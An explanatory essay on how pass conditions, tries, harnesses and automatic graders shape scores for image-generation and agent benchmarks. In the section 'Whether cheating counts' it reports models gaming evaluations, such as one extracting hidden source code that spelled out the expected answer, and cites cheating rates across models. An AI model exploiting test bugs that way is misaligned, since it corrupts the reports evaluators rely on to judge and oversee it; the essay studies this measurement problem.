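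Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino (2026) used this kind of paired scoring in *LaViSA* to test the reverse skill, matching a picture to a reading. They wrote 700 ambiguous sentences with two or three readings each and had DALL-E 3 draw a picture for every reading. The model sees a sentence, one of its pictures and the list of readings, and picks the reading that fits the picture. The first score is the share of pictures the model gets right, and the second is the share of sentences for which it gets every picture right. For a sentence with two readings, guessing gives 50% on the first score and 25% on the second.

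Gemma3-4B, a small open model, got 51.0% of the pictures right, about the same as guessing. Scored by sentence, it got 9.1%, much worse than guessing. A model that tends to choose the same reading whatever the picture shows would score roughly this way. Stronger models also scored lower by sentence than by picture. GPT-5.2 fell from 83.4% to 67.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 88.9% to 77.7%. Some of these errors may come from bad pictures, since the two people who checked the pictures matched 92.9% of them to the intended reading.

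### Ambiguous prompts and careless raters

Prompt writers miss some readings, so some ambiguity will show up only when several people rate the same picture and disagree. But raters also disagree because a picture is unclear or somebody wasn't paying attention.

*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google DeepMind and Google Research, provides the most detailed evidence on such disagreements. It used 2,000 prompts, half drawn from existing datasets and half written to cover particular skills such as counting or colour. Forty people gave about 108,000 answers about pictures from four image models, using four rating forms. On the first form, raters scored the whole picture from 1 to 5. On the second, they marked whether each word of the prompt matched the picture. On the third, they answered questions generated from the prompt, and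 on the fourth, they chose which of two pictures fitted the prompt better.

The models' ranking depended on both the prompts and the rating method. By average score, SDXL came first on the existing prompts and Muse on the newly written ones. On the existing prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second of four on the 1-to-5 scale and last on the list of questions. Part of this variation is noise, since SDXL and Muse performed about equally on the existing prompts under a proper significance test.

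Wiles and colleagues then kept only the prompts on which raters had mostly agreed, 531 of the existing ones and 725 of the new ones. On the new prompts, all the forms now gave the same result for every pair of models. On the existing prompts there were fewer conflicts, but some remained. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts left after this filtering may be easier. Rewording a prompt instead of dropping it keeps it in the test.

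Raters agreed closely about "five cats" and "a red motorcycle", even though "five" may allow a sixth and "red" has no sharp boundary. They disagreed about "a futuristic sculpture made of smooth metal", where the vagueness of "futuristic" matters, and about a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that a rater has to know to recognise. They also disagreed about soup that should be behind the cheese platter, to the left of the wine glasses and below the crackers. Ambiguity about point of view may explain this, and so may the number of things to check. Among the newly written prompts, those that divided raters averaged 82 characters and those they agreed on averaged 21.

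Raters therefore need to give reasons, because disagreement alone doesn't prove that a prompt is ambiguous. Each rater should say what the prompt requires and what the picture shows, preferably in separate sentences. If groups of raters interpret the prompt differently, the wording is ambiguous. One of Surge's raters, for example, said that the better picture depended on who was meant to wear the hat. If raters agree about the prompt but describe the picture differently, the picture is unclear, as with the red thing on the fox's mouth. Careless raters give reasons that don't fit the picture, even on easy items.

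Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and colleagues (2023), in *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, did this sorting for ambiguous questions about images. They grouped people's answers by the question each answer seemed to address, then rephrased the question for each group. If rephrasing removes most of the disagreement among the same raters, the original wording caused it.

It also helps to compare pictures made from the same prompt. On the existing prompts in the Gecko study, 44% of ratings on the word-by-word form were "unsure" for pictures by Google's Imagen, compared with 13% for those by Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both models had the same prompts, so ambiguous wording alone can't explain the gap.

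A more detailed rating form can reduce disagreement between graders. Raters of Imagen's pictures for the existing prompts reached an agreement of 0.81 when they marked single words and 0.64 when they gave one overall score, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The detailed forms were generally more reliable, though not for every model. This is a reason to give graders the list of marked words from the first step of the procedure along with the prompt.

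### When handling ambiguity is the ability

A reasonable objection is that ordinary requests are ambiguous, and a good assistant works out the most likely reading or asks for clarification. A model that can only follow unambiguous wording isn't much use.

This is true of assistants, but it doesn't justify an ambiguous test of compositionality. If a model responds to the hat prompt by drawing the man in the hat, the picture doesn't show whether it chose the less natural reading or ignored the grammar and drew the more usual scene. "Likeliest" is also ambiguous here, because the cat wears the hat in the likeliest reading of the sentence, but the man wears it in the likeliest scene. Mehrabi and colleagues add that several readings may be equally sensible, and that a user may want the strange one.

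Whether to remove ambiguity from a prompt depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the claim is that a model can put attributes on the right figures, the writer should remove the ambiguity. Templated prompts like those in the benchmark GenEval leave fewer readings open. If the claim is that a system gives ordinary users what they want, the test should include ambiguous requests and any step that interprets them. *T2I-Copilot* (2025), for example, describes a system in which language models interpret the prompt before an image model draws anything, so a pass is evidence about the language models and the image model together.

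Even then, the writer has to know which picture the imagined user wants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) handles this by starting from a very detailed description of an image, splitting it into single details, removing some of them and rewriting the rest as a natural request. The system under test can ask about the missing details, and the full description remains available for judging the final picture.

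The pass condition must also say which responses count. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies AI agents that write research reports, sorts their responses to vague requests into three groups: those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and carry on, and those that show no sign of noticing that anything is missing. A picture alone can't show whether an image system knowingly made an assumption or missed the ambiguity, so a test of whether it notices ambiguity has to let it reply in words.

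Asking questions can produce false passes too. A system that asks about every request would pass a test containing only vague ones, so the test should include clear requests on which a question counts as an error. In *CLEAT* (2026), an agent trained to ask when it needs to asked about 85.6% of vague instructions, and it decided correctly whether to ask on 84% of vague and clear instructions together. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how well they judged when to ask. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) gives a model a usable rule, which is to ask only if the missing information would change the answer. Unless the user sells plates, the number of children in a picture of a family having breakfast probably matters more than the pattern on the plates.

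Some prompts have no single intended picture. In *MAR-MAER* (2026), ten people rated pictures for 200 abstract or many-sided prompts, such as "freedom" and "the sound of silence". They judged whether each picture was a believable interpretation and whether five pictures for the same prompt differed meaningfully. Variety is a sensible goal for "freedom", but requiring it would be a bad test of the hat prompt, because a model that places the hat at random would show both arrangements among its five pictures about 94% of the time.

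## How many tries, how much help, and what counts as success

An unambiguous prompt can still make a poor test if the rule for passing is too lenient or too strict. In the bet, one correct image out of ten was enough to pass a prompt. When a model draws the right scene only occasionally, that rule can affect the result more than any word in the prompt.

### One success in ten

Suppose each image has a chance p of being right, independently of the others. All n images for a prompt are then wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, so

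chance of passing the prompt = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Under a *best-of-n rule*, a model passes an item if at least one of its n tries succeeds. If a model gets ten tries per prompt and each image has a 10% chance of being right, all ten will be wrong about 35% of the time, so the model passes about 65% of the time.

To win the bet, it has to pass at least three of the five prompts. If q is its chance of passing each one,

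chance of winning = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The terms give the probabilities of exactly three, four and five passes, and the 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose which prompts pass. When q is 65%, the terms are 34%, 31% and 12%, which add up to 77%. With one try per prompt, q falls to 10%, and the same model wins 0.9% of the time.

| Chance that one image is right | Passes a prompt, ten tries | Wins the bet, ten tries per prompt | Wins the bet, one try per prompt |
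|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.001% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Readers who know only that a model passed with ten tries can't tell whether it gets 20% or 90% of its images right. The ten images would show the difference, but readers can't see it if the graders report only whether at least one image was correct. If the rule instead required at least eight correct images out of ten, a model that is right 90% of the time would pass a prompt 93% of the time, and a model that is right 10% of the time would pass less than once in a million prompts.

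The formula can mislead, because it assumes the same chance on every prompt. DALL-E 3 got 22% of its images right in January 2024, and a model with that chance on every prompt would win the bet more than 99% of the time. DALL-E 3 fell short because most of its correct images were of the cat. Extra tries help if a model is unreliable, but they do very little if it can't draw what the prompt describes, such as a bell on a llama's tail. They also help less if a model keeps drawing nearly the same picture.

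Allowing ten tries is reasonable if the claim is about what a user can get out of a model, since someone who needs a poster can generate ten and throw away nine. It's a poor test of whether the model understands how the parts of a scene go together.

### Grading errors and extra models

The formula also applies to the grader's mistakes. Suppose a model never draws the right scene, but the grader wrongly accepts 5% of its images. With ten tries, the grader accepts at least one bad image on 40% of prompts, and the model wins the bet 32% of the time. With one try per prompt, it would win about 0.1% of the time. To keep false passes to 5% of prompts with ten tries, the grader could accept only about one bad image in 200.

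Wrongly rejecting a good image does less harm under this rule, because a model that draws the scene well will usually produce another one. Adding tries therefore reduces false failures but increases false passes.

Programmers have the same problem when they let a model write solutions until one passes automatic checks. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied this on two collections of programming exercises whose checks cover only part of what the code should do. Some wrong solutions pass such checks, and generating more solutions doesn't make an accepted one more likely to be correct. This limits accuracy, and using more computing power can't raise the limit.

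Accuracy also has a ceiling in the image example. If 10% of images are right, and the grader accepts all of those plus 5% of the rest, then 69% of accepted images are right, however many tries it takes to get one accepted. If only 1% of images are right, the share drops to 17%. Stroebl and colleagues conclude that no number of retries would let the weaker models match a single try by a sufficiently strong one. When they also counted the harm done by wrong solutions, the best number of tries was often below ten.

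Trying several models and reporting the best adds still more chances to pass, as Marcus objected. If none of Alexander's four models from September 2022 could draw the scenes, and each had an independent 32% chance of winning through grading errors, at least one would win 79% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since similar models tend to fail on the same prompts. Testers can fairly report the best model if they claim only that some model can do the task, but its score is probably too high, because luck helped it come first. They can correct for this by choosing the best model on one set of images and scoring it on a new set.

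### Every detail or most of them

The bet allowed plenty of tries but no errors of detail. An *atom* is any element of a prompt that can be checked separately: an object, a count, an attribute or a relation. If a model gets each atom right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it draws a ten-atom prompt perfectly about 35% of the time (0.9^10). It would need to get about 93% of atoms right to draw half of such prompts perfectly, and about 99% to draw 90% of them perfectly.

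The *strict score* is the share of tasks on which every required element is correct. This model's strict score is 35%, but it would score 90% with partial credit for each correct element. Both figures describe the same images, so a developer and a critic can seem to disagree about the model even when each quotes a true number.

Independence matters here too, because nobody can work out one score from the other without knowing how the errors cluster. A model that gets 90% of atoms right has a strict score of zero if every image contains exactly one error, but 90% if all the errors fall in a tenth of the images.

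Partial credit is a bad pass condition for compositionality, because most parts of a typical prompt don't test it. The cat prompt has seven parts: an oil painting, a man, a factory, a cat, a top hat, the man looking at the cat, and the cat wearing the hat. A model that puts the hat on the man but gets everything else right scores six out of seven, or 86%, although it failed on the one relation people argued about.

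Strict scores can't distinguish a model that gets every scene nearly right from one that draws nonsense, since both score zero. They also magnify the effect of wrong rejections. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct atoms, a perfect model passes only 82% of ten-atom prompts. Atom scores are still useful for finding out what went wrong, even if they don't decide which models pass.

Partial credit can make little sense for agents that change real records, because an agent that refunded the right order but also altered a stranger's account could earn most of the marks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. A program checks the records after each run, and the run passes only if every check succeeds, including checks for unrequested changes.

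### At least once or every time

Researchers who run a task several times usually report one of two measures. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which is the same as the best-of-n rule. *Pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. If the chance of success on each try is p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k.

*τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer service agents, introduced pass^k to measure whether a system succeeds at the same task in all k tries. An airline needs that consistency because it can't let an agent rebook a passenger five times and keep the best attempt. Pass@k instead measures whether a system succeeds in at least one of k tries, which suits code that somebody can check before using it.

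To estimate them, a tester runs each task n times, counts the c successes, and works out what would happen if somebody picked k of those runs at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The tester then averages over tasks. Applied to DALL-E 3's 50 images from January 2024, the formulas give:

| Measure | Cat (9 of 10 right) | Farmer (2 of 10 right) | Each of the other three | Average |
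|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 90% | 20% | 0% | 22% |
| pass@3 | 100% | 53% | 0% | 31% |
| pass^3 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| pass@10 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| pass^10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The same 50 verdicts can therefore give an average anywhere from 0% to 40%, depending on the measure. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that an estimate of zero, after no successes, doesn't mean the true chance of success is zero. A model that succeeds on one try in four will still fail ten tries in a row about 6% of the time.

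The same model can look strong, middling or poor depending on what counts as success. Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on every one of their tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, succeeded on 51.7% of single tries. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 10.9% of them every time.

Two models can differ much more in reliability than in their single-try averages. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi-K3 are nine points apart on single tries, at 66.5% and 57.4%, but 30 points apart on success in all 20 tries, at 47.5% and 17.6%. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed in all 20 tries only about 0.03% of the time. Instead, it succeeded every time on nearly half of the tasks and did much worse on the rest, while a larger share of Kimi-K3's successes came from tasks it passed only some of the time.

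Reports often leave out the details a reader would need to notice this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) finds that many papers give only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely state the number of runs.

When a report gives only a best-of-n figure, a reader can work out limits for the single-try rate. The programmer Simon Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. If the four tries are independent, the model's average success rate on a single try is between about 70% and 99.2%. Four tries may well be the right rule for a hacking skill, since an attacker can usually try again, but the result isn't comparable with another model's score on one try.

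### How much help

Every test of a model also tests its *harness*, the software that shows the model the task, passes on its actions and controls what it can look back at. A harness can help a model a great deal without giving it any answers.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games made by the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games have no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with human players. In September 2026, on games that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with what ARC Prize calls its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

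The difference is mainly one of memory. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it condenses a long conversation instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

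| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores are each the best of six. This hardly matters for the Provider Adapter, where even the worst setting scored 96.7%, but with the Standard harness the choice of setting makes a difference of 45 points. ARC Prize's testing policy also says that it uses a single run and doesn't average, so a gap of a point or two may be noise. (The policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run as well, yet all twelve of these results cost more than that.)

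ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the one to compare across providers because every model gets the same minimal interface. The interface supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model has to decide what to write down. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

ARC Prize's earlier reason for refusing special harnesses was that it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the people who build a system for a particular task. The Decoder reports that in tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. This result is a strong argument against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but a weak one against a general memory feature, which contains no information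 about any game.

OpenAI had complained about the common setup two months before Astra's release. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and condensed history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but its objection is reasonable. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may do badly without it for reasons that have little to do with its skill at puzzles.

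Using the same harness for every model makes scores comparable, but it doesn't guarantee that each score reflects what the model can do. Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the model and its memory features together can learn unfamiliar games of this kind, because remembering its reasoning wouldn't help if the reasoning were bad. A low score with the Standard harness is weaker evidence that a model can't learn them, because poor note-keeping could also explain it.

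Comparing scores from different harnesses misstates the difference between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely shared comparison, which TNW had also printed, set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. With both models on the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large improvement.

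ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result with separate labels. It also tested Astra in a third harness that let the model write and run its own code, and it describes those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so their results can't be fairly compared with Astra's in this harness.

### Whether cheating counts

Testers also have to decide what to do with a success achieved in the wrong way. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, and this decision changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

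METR expresses ability as a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, METR pays skilled people to do them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which slopes down from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

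chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b log t − a))

Here t is the human time, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit the results best. The horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, which happens when b log t = a.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

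When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
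|---|---|---|
| count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Suppose a model attempts a task six times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly once and cheats three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester drops those runs, and 83% if cheating counts as success. If it cheats in all six runs, the rate is 0% if cheating counts as failure and 100% if it counts as success, and dropping those runs leaves no data.

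METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which produces false failures when the model could have done the task honestly, while counting it as success produces false passes when the model couldn't have. Dropping the runs in which the model cheated works only if it would have done about as well in those runs as in the honest ones, which is doubtful if it cheats more on tasks it finds hard. In this case, dropping them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

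METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. They depend on how it detects and treats cheating. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with these tasks, and even the interval around the lowest estimate extends well past that. It thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, too. METR based its judgement that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

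Whether a pass condition accepts cheating can also change which model looks better, because some models cheat far more often than others. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives results from the testing company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those rates may not carry over to other tests.

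Long time horizons were hard to measure even without cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't, to bracket the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and its estimated time horizon of 12 hours had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its success-rate curve crosses 50% beyond them, and small changes in the data or method move that point a long way.

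The human times also depend on what counts as success, because METR averages only the attempts in which people finished the task. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more robust than any single horizon estimate.

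METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in its November update, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks can bring the 50% point back within the range that METR has measured, but METR still has to decide how to score a run in which the model cheats.

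## How automatic graders decide that an image matches its prompt

Rules about tries and partial credit only work if somebody can judge whether each image matches its prompt. In the bet, people looked at up to 50 images per model, but tests that compare many models need far more judgments. For *GenEval*, Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023) paid $3,600 for 6,000 human judgments of 1,200 images. At that price, a full run of their benchmark, with four images for each of 553 prompts, would cost about $6,600 per model. Developers who want a score after every change to a model therefore use automatic graders, which are built from AI models.

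An automatic grader replaces the condition "the picture matches the prompt" with something a computer can calculate. This replacement has its own loopholes, which depend on the grader's design.

### One similarity score

CLIPScore is the simplest design. It uses CLIP, a pair of neural networks that match pictures with captions. One network turns the picture into a list of numbers, the other does the same with the prompt, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

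CLIPScore = max(0, cos(picture, prompt))

Some versions multiply this by a constant. The score tends to be high if the picture and the prompt are about the same things, but no particular value means the picture is correct, so the tester has to choose a threshold. The score also doesn't check how those things are related. If the prompt is "a cat in a top hat", a picture of a man in a top hat looking at a cat may score about as well as the right picture, because it contains everything in the prompt. Winoground tests for this weakness.

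Ghosh and colleagues compared CLIPScore with human judgments, using whichever of four versions of CLIP agreed best with people and the best threshold for each kind of prompt. Even with these advantages, CLIPScore agreed with people on 80% of images overall, but on only 73% for counting and 68% for relative position. A similarity score also doesn't show why it is high or low. Two image models, SD-XL and IF-XL, got nearly the same CLIPScore (36.7 and 36.5), although 39% of SD-XL's counting pictures and 66% of IF-XL's passed a separate check of the number of objects.

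### An object detector with rules

That separate check was GenEval, which Ghosh and colleagues built to test one requirement at a time. It fills templates with everyday objects, ten colours, the numbers two to four and four relative positions. The 553 prompts cover six tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Example | What a picture needs to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 80 | a photo of a bench | a bench |
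| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | at least one of each |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags | exactly four handbags |
| Colour | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | a bicycle that the colour check calls red |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a dog right of a bench | both objects, with their centres in the right order |
| Two colours | 100 | a photo of a red cup and a blue bowl | both objects, each in its own colour |

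The grader works through each picture in the same way:

1. An object detector looks for the 80 kinds of object in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. It gives each object an outline, a box and a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. The grader ignores objects with a confidence below 0.3. For counting it raises this threshold to 0.9, because the detector tends to report too many objects when several of the same kind are close together.
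3. For position, it compares the centres of the boxes. Object B is to the right of object A if x_B > x_A + 0.1(w_A + w_B), where x is the horizontal position of a centre and w is the width of a box. The same rule with heights covers "above" and "below".
4. For colour, it cuts out the object, paints the background grey and has CLIP choose the best of the ten colours.
5. The picture passes if every check for its task succeeds, and otherwise it fails.

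The overall score is the average of the six task scores. The rules for position and colour settle what a prompt leaves open. "Right of" always means right as the viewer sees it, and every colour has to come from a fixed list.

Other rules are lenient. The one-object task checks only that the object is present. It makes up a sixth of the overall score, and the main image models of 2023, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, passed it 97% or 98% of the time. Except in the counting task, extra objects don't matter, so three books with two laptops pass as "a book and a laptop". For the same reason, a picture with a red cup, a blue cup, a red bowl and a blue bowl would presumably pass the two-colour example. A model that puts hats on everybody exploits the same loophole. The detector also can't count fingers, though it can count people.

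Ghosh and colleagues also ran the test on a system that searches a large database of existing images and returns the four that CLIP matches best to the prompt. This system passed 89% of the time on one object and 62% on colour, but only 3% on position and 0% on two colours. A database is more likely to contain a photo of a bench than one of a blue cow. These rates show roughly how often a system can pass each task without composing anything, so passing the two-colour task is much stronger evidence that a system can compose an image than passing the one-object task.

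In 2023, GenEval agreed with human raters on 83% of images, close to the 88% agreement between two raters. On the 860 images where all five raters agreed, it agreed with them 91% of the time. The figures cover only images from two models of that time and the search system, so they are weak evidence of GenEval's accuracy on later images.

A high percentage of agreement can also make a grader look better than it is. GenEval's verdicts matched people's on 95% of one-object pictures, but almost all of those pictures were correct, so a grader that passed every picture would have done at least as well. After a correction for chance, GenEval's agreement score on these pictures was about zero.

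### Questions about the picture

Detectors have no rule for lipstick on a fox. A more flexible approach uses a vision-language model, which can answer questions about a picture. In TIFA, a language model writes a list of questions about the prompt, along with the expected answers. A vision-language model then answers them from the picture, and the score is the share of answers that match:

TIFA = (number of expected answers given) / (number of questions)

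Davidsonian Scene Graph, a related method, breaks the prompt into its smallest separate claims and turns them into questions. Both methods can show which part of a picture is wrong. But averaging the answers gives partial credit, so a picture with the hat on the wrong head can still score well. A picture also loses no points for violating a requirement that the questions leave out.

How often a list of checks omits a requirement depends on the prompts. In *EPIC*, Mun, Cho and Ok (2026) describe a system that splits a prompt into separate checks, then generates and corrects images until they pass the checks. They had GPT-5.6 Sol review the lists, and it rated them complete for 97.6% of 800 templated prompts, but only 73.5% of 200 prompts from DrawBench, a more varied set. The exact figures are uncertain because a model did the reviewing, but the difference is large. Good results on templated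 prompts therefore don't show that a grader can handle prompts that people write freely.

VQAScore avoids the list by asking one question, "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No." The score is the probability that the vision-language model assigns to "Yes". This covers the whole prompt, but the model has to check everything at once. Marjit, Baiju and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynEval* that this can miss small distortions and errors confined to one part of the picture. They are promoting their own grader, but the weakness is plausible, because a picture with six correct details and one wrong one does mostly show the prompt. VQAScore also leaves the model to interpret any ambiguity in the prompt, and the score doesn't show which reading it used.

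Soft-TIFA combines the two approaches. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, write one question for each atom of a templated prompt, using templates for the questions too, so that none goes missing. The vision-language model gives a probability p for the right answer to each question. For a prompt with N atoms, there are two ways to combine them:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

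geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of correct atoms. Kamath and colleagues use the geometric mean for whole prompts because one low probability pulls it down much further. It is still far from a strict score, however. Suppose one atom is clearly wrong, with a probability of 5%, and all the others have 99%:

| Atoms in the prompt | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Plain product |
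|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 37% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 80% | 54% | 4.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 73% | 4.6% |

A person using the strict rule would fail all three pictures. The geometric mean gives the ten-atom picture 73%, and the same error lowers the score less as the prompt gets longer. This helps explain why the geometric mean was higher than the human strict score for all eight models that Kamath and colleagues tested. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric mean was 44.6%, while people found 31.0% of the pictures entirely correct.

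Soft-TIFA is nevertheless good at ranking pictures. Given a random pair of one correct and one incorrect picture, its geometric mean scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But a grader can rank pictures well and still score all of them too high, so accurate ranking doesn't mean that its average score equals the share of pictures that are correct.

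### When the grader stays the same and the models change

GenEval became a standard test, and papers on new image models often reported gains of 2 or 3 points on it. In December 2025 Kamath and colleagues published an audit of the test. They took one picture per prompt from each of eight models. For the six models whose developers had trained them with prompt rewriting, they also added pictures made from rewritten prompts. Three people judged every picture, for a total of 23,226 judgments. The raters answered separate questions about whether the picture matched the prompt and whether it was well made, so that an ugly but correct picture wouldn't count as wrong. All three agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

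| Model | GenEval | People | GenEval, rewritten prompts | People, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 79.2 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 82.5 | 92.8 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 79.6 | 95.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 87.2 | 94.8 |
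| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 96.7 |

Kamath and colleagues call this growing gap *benchmark drift*. Without prompt rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 75.4 on GenEval but 93.1 with human raters. GenEval ranked it third, behind Qwen-Image and Bagel, although human raters ranked it first. The GenEval scores also made it seem that there was plenty of room for improvement when there was hardly any left.

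GenEval's false failures outnumbered its false passes on Gemini's pictures. People rejected only 6.9% of the pictures, so false passes can't exceed that share. False failures therefore make up between 17.7% and 24.6% of all the pictures, which means GenEval rejected roughly a fifth or more of the correct ones. GenEval was slightly lenient towards Stable Diffusion 2.1 but became much too strict with later models, so an outdated grader doesn't necessarily become too lenient as models learn to satisfy it.

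The detector misses some objects partly because it was trained on COCO photographs, which usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. It recognised a table in an image generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but found none in Bagel's image of a dining table. Marjit and colleagues also report that detectors fail on artistic styles that are rare in their training data.

But some of the gap would have appeared even if the grader's error rates had never changed. A grader's score depends on two of them:

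score = share of correct pictures × (1 − false failure rate) + share of wrong pictures × false pass rate

Suppose a grader rejects 20% of correct pictures and accepts 20% of incorrect ones. If 42.5% of a model's pictures are correct, the grader reports 45.5%, because the errors nearly cancel out. If 93.1% are correct, it reports 75.9%, because there are too few mistaken acceptances to offset the mistaken rejections. These reported scores are close to GenEval's real scores for Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini. An error rate of around 20% is also close to the 17% disagreement of 2023, so the grader may have been about this inaccurate from the beginning.

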